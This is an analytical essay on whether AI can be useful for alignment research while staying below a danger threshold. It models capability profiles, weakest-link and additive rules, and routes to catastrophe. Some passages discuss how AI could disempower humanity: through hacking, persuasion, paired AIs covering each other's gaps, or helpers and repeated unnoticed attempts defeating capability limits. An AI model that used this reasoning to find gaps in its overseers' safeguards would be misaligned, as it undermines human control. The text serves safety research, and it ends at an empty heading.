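# Uneven AI Abilities and the Region Where AI Is Useful for Alignment Research but Still Manageable

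## One scale or many abilities: how the band is defined

Alignment research is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and of monitoring and restricting those systems in case they don't. It is a young field with few experts. Many people hope that AI can do much of this work, mostly for the sake of speed. Once AI systems can do the research that makes AI more capable, capabilities may improve too fast for human researchers to keep up. Safety work would then fall behind if it still depended on humans, but AI might speed it up enough to keep pace.

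*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a typical plan. Developers build AI agents that can run alignment experiments, and confirm that these agents aren't scheming (covertly pursuing their own goals). The agents then help assess the safety of the next, more capable generation, which helps assess the one after that. Humans hand over the main responsibility once the agents outperform them at every relevant task. Some early results are encouraging. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that agents working on alignment failures such as deception had found a method that beat experienced researchers' ideas.

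Bowkis and colleagues still worry about the plan. Some alignment questions have no clear criteria for judging answers, such as how far a good result on one model generalizes to a stronger one, and human judgement on these questions is systematically flawed. Agents that learn from human approval would tend to make the mistakes that human reviewers miss. The resulting safety assessments could look convincing but be badly wrong, even if no agent attempted sabotage.

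Even if that problem can be solved, the plan still needs AI that is good enough at research to help but not yet able to do irreparable damage if its developers have misjudged it.

### Carlsmith's sweet spot

In *AI for AI safety* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith named the zone of development that meets both requirements the "AI for AI safety sweet spot". In this zone, the most advanced AI systems can radically improve humanity's ability to handle AI risk, if people manage to get this work out of them. Any attempt by these systems to disempower humanity would also have at most a trivial chance of success, given the efforts people have made to prevent it.

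The second condition concerns what an AI could do, regardless of what it wants. An AI that could take over if it chose to is outside the sweet spot, even if it is perfectly loyal. Carlsmith calls this region the "spicy zone", because safety there depends on the AI's motives.

The upper limit also depends partly on the world around the AI. Carlsmith calls efforts to take away an AI's dangerous options "countermeasures". They could include better computer security, monitoring for AI systems that have escaped their developers' control, tools that detect manipulation, and cheap diagnostics against engineered diseases. Better countermeasures raise the limit, so an AI that is too dangerous one year could be inside the sweet spot the next if people have patched the software it would have attacked. AI can also help build countermeasures, so people can use time in the sweet spot to widen it.

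Only countermeasures that people have put in place should count. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay pointed out that the most capable AI a company could safely deploy if it did everything right may differ a lot from the most capable one it can safely deploy given how well it actually coordinates internally.

If the world can slow AI development only by a limited amount, there is a case for pausing inside the sweet spot, where AI can do a lot of safety research during the pause. In an earlier pause, AI would be less capable of helping, and a later one would mean working with systems that could already disempower everyone. Carlsmith doesn't think this argument settles the matter. Early restraint might make later restraint easier, through practice and coalition-building, and a plan to race to the edge of danger and then stop raises doubts about whether stopping would work.

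Carlsmith is also unsure that the sweet spot exists. On what the essay calls a "no sweet spot view", any AI that could help radically could also disempower humanity, despite the countermeasures. A footnote adds that AI might even become that dangerous before it becomes that useful. The sweet spot might also exist but be so narrow that AI development passes through it too fast for it to matter.

Carlsmith's follow-up essay, *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (also from 2025), is more hopeful about the order of events. It argues that an AI able to cause a loss of control could probably also do alignment research at the level of top human experts, partly because a rogue AI would eventually need to solve the alignment problem for itself. This argument is fairly convincing for an AI that is about equally good at everything, but less so for one with uneven abilities. An AI that was brilliant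 at breaking into computers and persuading people might do its damage first and face its own alignment problem later.

### Profiles, edges and the band

An overall score is not enough to describe a lopsided system precisely. A capability profile, c = (c₁, c₂, …, cₙ), instead lists the system's levels on several abilities. For example, c₁ might be skill at running experiments, c₂ skill at breaking into computers, and c₃ strategic reasoning, which means planning over long periods while other agents respond.

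*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, describes three ways to choose what goes into a profile of an AI's abilities: by cognitive abilities such as memory and reasoning, by practical skills such as coding and writing, or by the tasks people use AI for. The cognitive lists have ten to twenty main categories, while one European catalogue of professional skills has about 14,000 entries. The choice matters for safety because a profile that leaves out persuasion can't reveal a danger that comes through persuasion.

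Now let U(c) be the usefulness of a system with profile c, meaning how much it could speed up alignment research if its developers got its best work out of it. Let D(c) be its danger, meaning how able it is to cause a catastrophe despite existing safeguards. Pick a threshold u for substantial usefulness and a threshold d for unacceptable danger. The band is then the set of all profiles that are useful enough and not too dangerous:

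B = { c : U(c) ≥ u and D(c) < d }

The usefulness edge is the boundary where U(c) reaches u, and the danger edge is the boundary where D(c) reaches d.

This definition adapts Carlsmith's two conditions. A catastrophe can fall short of disempowering humanity, so the danger edge may come earlier than Carlsmith's upper limit. Alignment research is also only one way AI could help. Carlsmith notes that different kinds of help may have different sweet spots, and that AI might become good at helping people coordinate before it becomes good at alignment research.

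The width of the band depends heavily on where u is set. Carlsmith's follow-up essay focuses on an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product, a phrase borrowed from the alignment researcher Jan Leike), meaning AI that safely does every cognitive task in alignment research at least as well as top human experts. Requiring only a substantial speed-up sets a lower bar and so makes the band wider. The warning from Bowkis and colleagues also implies that U(c) shouldn't simply count output, because a system that writes a thousand plausible papers with errors nobody can find may do more harm than good.

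D(c) also depends on the safeguards, though the notation doesn't show it. Better safeguards raise the limit on a single scale, but with many abilities they move the danger edge further in some directions than in others. For example, secure software protects well against an AI whose main strength is hacking but does little against one whose main strength is persuasion.

### When one scale is enough

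Carlsmith mostly works with a single scale. *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, the essay before *AI for AI safety* in the same series, places the power of AI systems along one rough dimension. In a footnote, Carlsmith grants that capability is really "extremely multi-dimensional" and says the model extends naturally, since "the point is to avoid unsafe regions of capability space". That seems right, but the extension is unnecessary under one condition.

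Suppose every system anyone can build lies on a single curve through ability space, and no ability gets worse along the curve. Then a system's position on the curve, t, determines all of its abilities. If usefulness and danger also rise along the curve, usefulness reaches its threshold at some position t₁ and danger reaches its own at some position t₂. The band is the interval t₁ ≤ t < t₂. The no-sweet-spot view is that t₂ ≤ t₁, which leaves the band empty.

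The curve doesn't have to be straight. AI systems could be far better at mathematics than at interpreting pictures at every stage of development and still all lie on one curve, so uneven abilities alone don't rule out a single scale. The single scale fails when systems are uneven in different ways, so that two have the same overall score but only one is in the band.

In an invented example, usefulness depends only on experimental skill, e, and danger only on strategic reasoning, s, both measured from 0 to 10. The usefulness threshold is 6 and the danger threshold is 7.

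- If every system has e = s, the band runs from level 6 up to level 7.
- If developers can keep e three points ahead of s, the band begins at s = 3 (where e is already 6) and still ends at s = 7. It is four times as wide.
- If s runs two points ahead of e, a system reaches e = 6 only when s = 8. Development along this path never enters the band.

Even with pessimistic thresholds, some systems can fall in the band. If we lower the danger threshold to 5, no system with e = s is in the band, but a system with e = 8 and s = 3 still is.

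The example is simplified because it gives each edge its own ability. If the same abilities set both edges, changing the ability profile helps little. Real edges also depend on several abilities at once. Their shape depends on whether the weakest ability decides the result or strengths in some abilities make up for weaknesses in others.

Bowkis and colleagues model AI development as a sequence of agents, each with a fixed capability profile and each more capable than the last. If no ability falls from one agent to the next, a rising curve can always be drawn through the whole sequence, so the history of one developer's models can't settle whether the condition holds. A better test is whether other developers, or other training choices, produce systems that lie off that curve.

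Carlsmith has a related worry, which he calls "uneven capability arrival." The abilities that safety work needs may come much later than those needed to automate research on making AI more capable. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), a post on the computer scientist Boaz Barak's blog, cites unevenness as a reason to expect no separate period for AI-led safety research before powerful agents are in use at scale. It points out that frontier systems range from middle-school to graduate level depending on the domain, and that industries will adopt them at different speeds. This is a good objection to treating the band as a period with a clear start, but it doesn't show that the band is empty.

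### Jagged systems

This unevenness is usually called jaggedness, meaning how much a system's strengths and weaknesses vary relative to human performance. The term comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a 2023 study in which Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave some of 758 management consultants access to GPT-4. On a set of 18 tasks, consultants with access completed 12.2% more of the work and did it 25.1% faster. On a different task, which the researchers chose because it was beyond GPT-4's abilities, 84% of the consultants without AI got the right answer, compared with 71% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who also received an introduction to prompting.

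AI has improved enormously since then and is still jagged. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, count among the recent gains some AI-assisted, formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous mathematical question about the equations of fluid flow. They also present a picture of some coffee mugs, and several models from different companies failed to count the mugs that had no steam rising from them. (There are four.)

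Such failures are rarer than the anecdote suggests. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the exam's questions correctly on a single try, and averaged 85.8% when they had to be right on every repeated try and every close variant of a question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Counting mugs also may not matter to either edge of the band. An AI that works in text and code could do a lot of alignment research, and perhaps a lot of harm, even if its visual perception is poor. A missing ability changes the band only if the AI's usefulness or danger depends on it.

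Morris and colleagues argue that jaggedness could raise or lower risk. A system with superhuman skill in coding or science but little sense of context might pursue a narrow objective without anticipating the consequences, which makes accidents and misuse more likely. But the same system may also be unable to carry out a complex plan across many domains without human help, which makes a loss of control less likely. Their proposed single-number index of jaggedness can't show where a system falls relative to the band, because a strong experimenter with poor strategic reasoning could get the same score as a strong strategist with poor experimental skill.

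Three questions remain. The first is whether the band is best described as a region across many abilities, or whether real systems stay so close to one rising curve that an interval describes it well enough. The second is which abilities make a system useful enough to enter the band, and which make it too dangerous to stay there. The third is whether developers can build systems that are strong in the abilities needed for alignment research and weak in those needed to cause a catastrophe. This would fail if the two sets of abilities were the same, or if they differed but training one ability reliably improved the others.

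## Theory: the weakest ability or the sum of abilities?

The usefulness U(c) and the danger D(c) each combine a list of abilities into one number, and the rule for combining them can matter as much as the abilities themselves. Under an additive rule, strength in one ability makes up for weakness in another, so an AI that writes superb code but plans badly could still be dangerous because of its coding. (Designers of psychological tests call such scoring rules compensatory.) Under a weakest-link rule, the lowest of the required abilities sets the result, so the same AI's bad planning would keep the danger low however well it coded.

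Economists have worked on the same problem for decades, because a business also turns many inputs into one output. Their formulas cover cases where the weakest input limits the output, cases where the inputs add up, and cases in between.

### From the average to the minimum

The most common formula is

Y = (w₁x₁^r + w₂x₂^r + … + wₙxₙ^r)^(1/r)

Here the x's are the levels of the inputs (or abilities), the w's are weights that add up to 1, and r controls how well the inputs replace one another. Economists call this the constant-elasticity formula, after the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − r). If the relative price of two inputs changes by 1%, buyers change the ratio of the amounts they use by about σ%. Inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

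The economist Charles Jones (2010) pointed out in *Intermediate Goods and Weak Links in the Theory of Economic Development* that statisticians call this expression the power mean, a family that includes most of the familiar averages. The table applies it to two equally weighted abilities, one at 0.9 and the other at 0.3.

| r | σ | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| towards +∞ | – | maximum | 0.90 |
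| 1 | infinite | ordinary average (additive) | 0.60 |
| towards 0 | 1 | geometric mean | 0.52 |
| −1 | 0.5 | harmonic mean | 0.45 |
| towards −∞ | 0 | minimum (weakest link) | 0.30 |

As r falls, the weaker ability counts for more. Jones used this to help explain why some countries are so much poorer than others. A firm that knows exactly how to make socks still produces few if the power keeps failing or nobody can supply spare parts.

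The sign of r is especially important for superhuman abilities. If r is negative, a weak ability limits the result. For example, with two equally weighted abilities and r = −1, the result can never exceed twice the weaker one, however strong the other becomes. If r is zero or positive, there is no limit, and enough coding skill could in principle make up for almost any lack of planning skill.

Abilities have no natural units, so an estimate of r means little until someone fixes how to measure them. For example, squaring all the scores in the table would keep the abilities in the same order, so the same ones would still have the minimum and maximum scores. But the averages would change, and a rule that was additive on the old scale would no longer be additive on the new one.

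### Weak links in the economy

Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, proposed a different formula for work in which a mistake at any step can ruin the product. The name comes from the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because one kind, the rubber seals called O-rings, malfunctioned in the cold. Leaving out capital, Kremer's expected output is

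E(y) = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ × nB

There are n tasks, and B is the output per worker if everyone performs perfectly. Each q is the average share of the product's value that remains after a worker does that task. A q of 0.95 could mean a 5% chance of making the product worthless, or a certain loss of 5% of its value.

Small weaknesses compound across tasks. If ten tasks each have a q of 0.95, the product keeps 60% of its value on average. If each has a q of 0.99, it keeps 90%. Unlike a pure minimum, this result falls as tasks are added, even if the lowest q stays the same, and rises a little when the highest q improves.

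Kremer also assumed that quantity can't replace quality, so two mediocre chefs can't replace one good one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, makes the same point about AI research. Standard growth models imply that enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's original GPT models. If that is as implausible as it sounds, running a million copies of an AI won't supply an ability that the AI lacks.

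However, repeated tries can make up for a weak ability if the AI can tell when it has succeeded and failures have few consequences. If an AI succeeds at a step half the time, it has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent tries. A gap in ability therefore gives little protection on steps the AI can repeat unnoticed, such as searching for a flaw in a copy of some software. It gives more protection on steps where a single failure alerts people, such as lying to a suspicious colleague.

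Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, set the elasticity between tasks at 0.3 for the economy as a whole, which is close to the weakest-link end. In their version of the formula, total output can't exceed the output of any one task, even if output on every other task is infinite. They rely on studies of how well machines replace workers. Most of these studies put the elasticity below 1, and one survey of the literature arrives at 0.3. Computers' share of US business income has also fallen from about 4.3% to 3.0% since 2000, even though computers have become enormously more powerful. This is what one would expect if having more of one input mostly made the other inputs relatively scarcer.

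Jones and Tonetti also calculate that if American businesses had kept improving their machines after 1950 but automated no more tasks, about 87% of the growth in productivity up to 2023 would have disappeared. The tasks that people still did by hand limited the gains from better machines, and growth continued because machines took over more of those tasks. In their simulations of the future, growth explodes only once the last weak links are automated.

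Some people think weak links will hold AI back less than this. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces much of the disagreement about AI and growth to the question of how much weak links matter.

These estimates don't transfer directly to the abilities of a single AI, because an elasticity between welding and accounting is little evidence of whether coding can replace strategic reasoning in an attempt to seize power. They do show that treating complicated work as the sum of its parts is a bad default, and that the claim that only the weakest part matters is too strong for most such work.

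### Danger: the most open route

An AI could cause a catastrophe in several ways. It might break into critical computer systems, help to engineer a disease, or persuade people to give it control. Call each of these a route. Any one route may need several abilities together, but the AI needs only one route. The natural model therefore uses a minimum within each route and a maximum across them:

D(c) = max over routes k of ( min over the abilities i that route k needs of cᵢ )

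Routes require different amounts of each ability, so cᵢ should be the AI's level of ability i relative to the amount the route requires. Safeguards work by raising that amount.

The danger stays below its threshold only if every route requires at least one ability in which the AI falls short. The same weakness can block many routes. If every route required strategic reasoning, weak strategic reasoning would be enough to keep the AI below the threshold. But if even one route didn't require it, that weakness alone would not be enough.

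Nobody has a complete list of routes. Adding a route to the list can raise D(c) but never lower it, so an estimate based on known routes is a lower bound on the danger. An evaluator who finds that the AI lacks some ability required by each known route has good evidence that it can't take those routes, but much weaker evidence that it isn't dangerous.

On a graph with coding ability on the horizontal axis and strategic ability on the vertical axis, the boundary between safe and dangerous systems is a sloping line if danger depends on the sum of the two abilities. If there is only one route to harm and it needs both abilities, the boundary is a corner, and a system below the corner is safe however good it is at coding. A second route that needs only coding adds a vertical boundary through that safe area, and systems to the right of it are dangerous even if they are weak at strategy.

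Which of these pictures is right depends partly on the kind of catastrophe. Morris and colleagues argue that complex catastrophic actions, such as planning a biological attack, usually combine reasoning, coding and knowledge of the field rather than depend on a single narrow skill. They conclude that developers should watch a system's general floor of ability as well as its peaks, since a rising floor may mean the system is becoming able to carry out such plans. This follows from the minimum rule, under which the floor limits what the system can do.

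Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, is more worried about AI's strongest abilities. Jones argues that weak links slow down the benefits of AI but may speed up the risks, because damage to one link in society's chain can do great harm. Jones's example is an AI that is superhuman at software engineering, but not necessarily exceptional at anything else, and helps a malicious person hack the financial system or a virology lab.

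The person in this example helps the AI by supplying a motive and a plan. Such helpers are a serious problem for any argument that relies on gaps in an AI's abilities. If the AI has level cᵢ in some ability and the best available helper has level hᵢ, the pair's level is roughly the larger of the two. The helper could be a malicious user, an employee who doesn't know what the work is for, a software tool or another AI. Morris and colleagues note that tools such as search engines and code generators can substantially change what a model can do, and they suggest also measuring the whole system that includes those tools.

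Two AI systems can also fill each other's gaps. One that codes very well but can't plan and another that plans very well but can't code might each be harmless alone, but together they would have neither gap. Testing them separately wouldn't reveal what they could do together.

Taking the larger of the two levels probably overstates what a helper adds. The partners have to communicate, which takes time and gives monitors something to detect. Some tasks also need both abilities at once. For example, a human strategist may be little help to an AI that has to change its plan within seconds during a break-in. Gaps in an AI's abilities should therefore protect better against an AI acting alone than against deliberate misuse, where a capable person is helping from the start.

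### Usefulness: additive until people are the bottleneck

One could model usefulness for alignment research in the same way, with each project requiring a set of abilities, but the AI need not have them all, because developers want the project to succeed and will gladly fill its gaps. An AI with poor research judgement can still write the code and run the experiments while people choose the questions and interpret the results. The only loss is the time people spend making up for its weakness.

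A research project might take a team 100 days, with 60 spent on coding and experiments and 40 on judgement. If AI saves 30 days of coding, the project takes 70 days. If it also saves 10 days of judgement, the project takes 60. At this stage usefulness is close to additive, because each day saved shortens the project by a day, whether it comes from coding or judgement.

It stops being additive when the remaining human work takes up most of the time. If AI made all the coding instantaneous, the project would still take 40 days, and no further progress in coding would shorten it. Engineers know this limit as Amdahl's law, which comes from the design of computers. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies it to scientific progress. If a share f of the work becomes S times faster, then

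total speed-up = 1 / (1 − f + f/S)

With f = 0.6, as in the example, making the coding ten times faster makes the whole project 2.2 times faster, and even infinitely fast coding would make it only 2.5 times faster. Blekhman gives a more extreme example in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*. If reading the literature and forming hypotheses take up 5% of a project, making them 100 times faster shortens the project by less than 5%. Blekhman argues that slow physical experiments and months of waiting for peer review set the pace. Most alignment research runs on computers and can avoid many of these delays, but it still depends on people's time.

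Amdahl's law is the constant-elasticity formula with r = −1, where the x's are the speeds of the different kinds of work and the weights are the shares of time they originally took. So for the same project, usefulness can be additive when measured in days saved and have a weak link when measured by overall speed.

Whether one strong ability is enough to reach the usefulness edge therefore depends on where one puts the threshold. Speeding up the example project by 50% requires saving a third of the time, which strong coding can do alone. Speeding it up tenfold requires saving 90 of the 100 days, which coding alone cannot do. The extreme case is a handoff, in which AI systems do nearly all safety research and make the related decisions without detailed human checking. Humans no longer fill the gaps in the systems' abilities, so the handoff works only if the weakest necessary ability is good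 enough.

The human share of the work may also grow, because if AI produces far more results, someone has to check them. If checking took 20 extra days, the project with instantaneous coding would take 60 days instead of 40. In a version of Kremer's model where workers can spot a mistake before passing the product on, the most skilled people should do the last steps, since errors there waste the most work. Rembrandt, for example, left much of the figure to assistants and then painted the face and hands himself. For alignment research, this suggests saving the best human reviewers for final safety judgements. That works only if the reviewers can recognize the errors, which Bowkis and colleagues doubt for questions without clear criteria.

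No one knows how much of the work must stay human. *AI's most important number has never been measured* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that published estimates come from studies of how people currently spend their time, and that none measures the minimum human time the work requires. This share limits the possible speed-up to 20-fold if 5% of the work must stay human, and to 100-fold if 1% must.

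A dispute over *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly automates AI research, was partly about this issue. The forum post *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl’s Law* examined the scenario's case for fast progress. In *Couldn’t the Amdahl’s Law argument work in the opposite direction*, a discussion of that post, one participant suggested reading each milestone in the scenario as a statement about the weakest ability. On this reading, a "superhuman coder" must beat every research engineer at every engineering task, including whichever one would otherwise be the bottleneck. This is a fair way to define a milestone, and it makes the speed-up afterward more plausible, but it also makes the milestone harder to reach.

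Amdahl's law is too pessimistic because it assumes that researchers keep doing the same project in the same way. A team with nearly free experiments might run thousands of them and need less judgement for each discovery. Tadepalli's model allows for this. In the model, AI can do a share α of research tasks, and people and computing power go wherever they are most productive. If AI labour became unlimited, research output could grow by a factor of at most (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ)). The table gives this ceiling for three values of the elasticity σ, which are 0 (complete weakest-link), the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use for the economy, and the 0.61 that Tadepalli adopts from an existing model of AI automation.

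| Share of tasks AI can do | σ = 0 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2× | 2.7× | 5.9× |
| 90% | 10× | 27× | 366× |
| 99% | 100× | 720× | 134,000× |

The column for σ = 0 matches the limit from Amdahl's law. The other columns are far higher because abundant automated work can partly replace scarce human work. All these figures are upper limits. Real computing power is limited, and research would come nowhere near the largest figures. Still, the table shows how much the limit depends on the elasticity. Tadepalli considers any elasticity from 0 to 0.83 possible for research tasks.

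Cost matters as well as ability. Tadepalli asks when AI progress could keep accelerating without more computing power or more researchers, and finds that the range of tasks AI can do and the work it does per unit of computing power must both grow fast enough. The slower of the two sets the pace, making it another weakest link. Each requires a return on research effort above 1, and the central estimates are 3.45 for the range of tasks and only 1.07 for efficiency. A capability profile that leaves out cost can therefore overstate how useful a system is, since an AI that could replace a top researcher but cost as much to run as a hundred of them wouldn't speed up research much.

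Experiments can be a bottleneck even if AI supplies all the thinking. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how well research labour can replace computing power, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages in that time, so they looked at how far the companies shifted from people to computers in response. The shift was large and implies an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which would make the two good substitutes.

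But AI models also grew, so a test on a near-frontier model became more expensive even as each calculation became cheaper. When Whitfill and Wu measured the number of near-frontier experiments a company could afford, instead of its raw computing power, the estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. Their model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

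Neither estimate is very reliable, because there are only 27 observations and Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research computing. They assumed that it was always a third of the computing used for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. They warn that this assumption could badly distort the second estimate in particular, because it implies that the number of frontier experiments never changed. Still, the difference between the two versions suggests that AI labour should help most with alignment questions that researchers can study on small models or by argument, and least with those that need repeated tests on the largest models.

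### Two profiles with the same average

The choice of rule can change how two AIs compare. In a hypothetical example, profile A scores 0.9 in coding, 0.6 in judgement and 0.3 in strategy, while profile B scores 0.6 in all three. Both average 0.6, but A's lowest score is 0.3 and B's is 0.6.

Suppose human colleagues fill the gaps in an AI's abilities, so that its usefulness is the mean of its coding and judgement scores, with a threshold of 0.7. Suppose also that its danger is the minimum of its coding and strategy scores and becomes unacceptable at 0.5. A's usefulness is then 0.75 and its danger is 0.3, so A is in the band. B scores 0.6 on both measures, so it is not useful enough and is too dangerous.

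Changing any one of the rules pushes A out.

| Change to the rules | Usefulness of A | Danger of A | Is A in the band? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.30 | yes |
| Danger is the mean of coding and strategy | 0.75 | 0.60 | no |
| Usefulness is the minimum of coding and judgement | 0.60 | 0.30 | no |
| A second route needs coding alone | 0.75 | 0.90 | no |
| A helper supplies strategy at 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.80 | no |

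B, the even system, scores 0.6 for both usefulness and danger in every row. Its abilities are all equal, so their average, minimum and maximum are the same, and a helper with better strategy doesn't change the scores because B's coding is still the limit. B's danger hardly depends on the rule, while the jagged system's danger ranges from half of B's to one and a half times B's. Jaggedness therefore makes an AI's safety harder to judge, even where it makes the AI safer.

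A can stay in the band even if the rules are somewhat less extreme than a pure average and a pure minimum. With the constant-elasticity formula and equal weights, A is useful enough if the elasticity between coding and judgement is above about 0.29, and safe enough if the elasticity between coding and strategy is below about 0.80. The two elasticities could even be the same. If both were 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses, A's usefulness would be 0.73 and its danger 0.47, so it would still be in the band, but only just. It would stay there because its strategy is much further below its coding than its judgement is, and a larger gap lowers the combined score more under any rule with some complementarity.

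### Does jaggedness make AI safer?

Jaggedness might lower the risk of a loss of control, as Morris and colleagues suggest, but this depends on which abilities each route to that loss requires. Of two systems with the same average ability, the more uneven one usually has a weaker weakest ability and a stronger strongest one. Routes that require every ability are therefore harder for it, while routes that require only its strengths are easier.

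The number of routes matters as much as their length. Suppose an AI has a 50% chance of being strong enough in any given ability, and each route needs three abilities. With one route, the chance that it is open is 12.5%. With ten routes that share no abilities, the chance that at least one is open is 74%, or 27% if each route needs five abilities. Real routes do share abilities, which lowers the chance that at least one is open, because one missing ability can close several routes. The argument for jaggedness is therefore much stronger if nearly all routes need the same hard-to-replace ability. Strategic reasoning is the obvious candidate, but capability tests are needed to find out how often it is necessary.

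The argument also holds only if the abilities within a route are true complements, and at very high levels of skill they may not be. An AI that can attack ten thousand targets doesn't need to plan carefully which one to choose. One that steals enough money can pay people to plan for it. Here the AI uses a strength to get around a weakness, so its danger is closer to the sum of its abilities than it would be if every ability were required.

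Helpers have to be available for research but not for harm. That is a reasonable assumption for an AI that a company uses only internally, with trusted staff and close monitoring. It is much less reasonable if anybody can use the AI, or if someone has stolen its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Two copies of the same model could therefore be on different sides of the danger edge because different people have access to them.

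Human help must also remain sufficient for the goal. A jagged AI can be in the band when the goal is to double the speed of alignment research, but be useless for a handoff. Developers who want to speed up research further will have an incentive to improve the AI's weakest abilities, since these limit the research. If weakness in some of those abilities was keeping the AI safe, the pressure to make it more useful will also push it towards the danger edge.

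The conclusion then depends on whether research and catastrophe need different abilities. The example assumes that A's judgement can be 0.6 while its strategy is 0.3. But choosing a promising research direction and planning a takeover both require thinking many steps ahead under uncertainty. Research judgement may not require outwitting opponents, which is some reason to think that an AI can be better at one than the other. If they are largely the same ability, raising judgement to 0.6 would also raise strategy, and profile A could not exist.

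## Statistical studies: how many separate abilities do test scores show?

Profile A needed fairly good judgement combined with poor strategy. Nobody has good measurements of those two abilities, but hundreds of AI models have scores on dozens of benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. If the models that do well on one benchmark also do well on all the others, real systems lie close to a single curve through ability space, and an interval may describe the band well enough. If some models are strong on one group of benchmarks and others on a different group, some systems lie off the curve, and developers may have some choice about which abilities come first.

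### One large component and a small one

Researchers usually look for shared abilities using principal component analysis. It starts from a table with one row for each model and one column for each benchmark.

1. Subtract the average from each column and divide by the column's spread, so that each number shows how far a model is above or below the other models.
2. Give each benchmark a weight and add up each model's weighted scores. Choose the weights (keeping their overall size fixed) that make these totals differ as much as possible between models. The totals are the first component.
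3. Find a second component in the same way, but require it to be uncorrelated with the first. Continue until the components account for all the differences.
4. Do the same with random numbers in a table of the same shape. A component no bigger than its random counterpart is probably noise.

Each component accounts for a share of the variance, a standard measure of how much the scores differ. If every pair of n benchmarks has the same correlation ρ, the first component's share is

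ρ + (1 − ρ)/n

If every pair of benchmarks has a correlation of 0.5, for example, the first component's share of the variance is 75% with two benchmarks but 52.5% with twenty. A study with few benchmarks therefore tends to report a more dominant first component, even if its benchmarks are no more correlated.

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, has one of the larger collections of scores. Its *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* analysed benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. The first component captured about half the variance. Its weights were all positive and fairly similar, ranging among the main benchmarks from 0.30 for graduate-level science questions to 0.19 for the hardest tier of a mathematics benchmark. The component is therefore close to a plain average of the scores, and "general capability" is a reasonable name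 for it.

The second component was only borderline distinguishable from noise. It had positive weights on benchmarks where the AI acts as an agent, by doing office work in a simulated company, operating a computer or playing the factory-building game Factorio. It had negative weights on understanding videos, visual reasoning about physics and very hard mathematics. A colleague of the analyst immediately recognized the pattern as characteristic of Claude. The five models with the highest values were all Claude models, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI. The remaining components looked like noise.

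Epoch AI filled the table's many gaps with estimates based on the nearest available data. This may have made the models look more alike than they are, since an estimated score can't show an unexpected strength.

### How much is just progress over time?

Epoch AI has also compared benchmarks in pairs. Among 17 benchmarks, the median rank correlation (which uses only the order of the models) is 0.73. It is 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. (The page's analysis section lists these two figures in the opposite order, but its summary gives them this way and describes the correlations across categories as slightly lower.)

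A correlation of 0.68 is high, but models can still have quite different ability profiles. If the scores followed a bell curve, the standard deviation on one benchmark among models with the same score on the other would still be 73% of the standard deviation among all models. Some of that variation would be measurement error, and the rest would come from models that depart from the usual relationship between the two scores.

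The models in these comparisons can be released years apart. One benchmark covers models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025. GPT-2 XL does worse than any recent model at practically everything, so including it raises the correlations without showing how two recent models differ.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, tried to remove this effect. On five benchmarks and 19 models, the first component captured 90% of the variance. Krakauer then fitted a straight line to the scores on each benchmark over time, and analysed only how far each model was above or below the line for its release date. The first component still captured 77%. Progress over time therefore explains only part of the pattern, and a model that is unusually good for its date on one benchmark tends to be unusually good on the others. The first component of human intelligence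 tests typically captures less, 40% to 60%, but the formula above shows that small sets of tests, such as these five benchmarks, exaggerate the first component.

After removing the first component, Krakauer found that seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks were negative, and reads this as a sign of specialized abilities hidden beneath the general one. But this result is nearly unavoidable, because the five benchmarks have almost equal weights in the first component. What remains of each model's five scores must therefore add up to about zero, so a model that is above zero on some benchmarks has to be below it on others. That alone would make the average correlation about −0.25, and Krakauer found −0.24.

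The few positive correlations include those between competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions (0.59) and between school mathematics and writing short programs (0.53). These pairings might reflect a difference between hard reasoning and routine execution. However, the first correlation was 0.92 among models from 2023 and early 2024 but only 0.13 among models from the following half-year, and each estimate comes from eight models at most. Krakauer also found that the general component weakened when reasoning models arrived in late 2024, but that last group had only four models.

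A larger analysis, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), found only one dimension. Across 156 models and ten benchmarks, a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance. The study used factor analysis, which is closely related to component analysis. The main difference, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), is that a factor model gives each benchmark its own error term, so it can separate the quirks of one test from the abilities being measured. The 156-model study presents its result partly as a criticism of the benchmarks, since many of them may measure the same thing.

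The evidence so far favours something close to a single curve, but AI systems may still be better at some things than others. All these methods begin by subtracting each benchmark's average, which also removes any unevenness that every model shares. Jaggedness is unevenness relative to people, so component analysis can miss it by comparing AIs only with one another.

### The capability index

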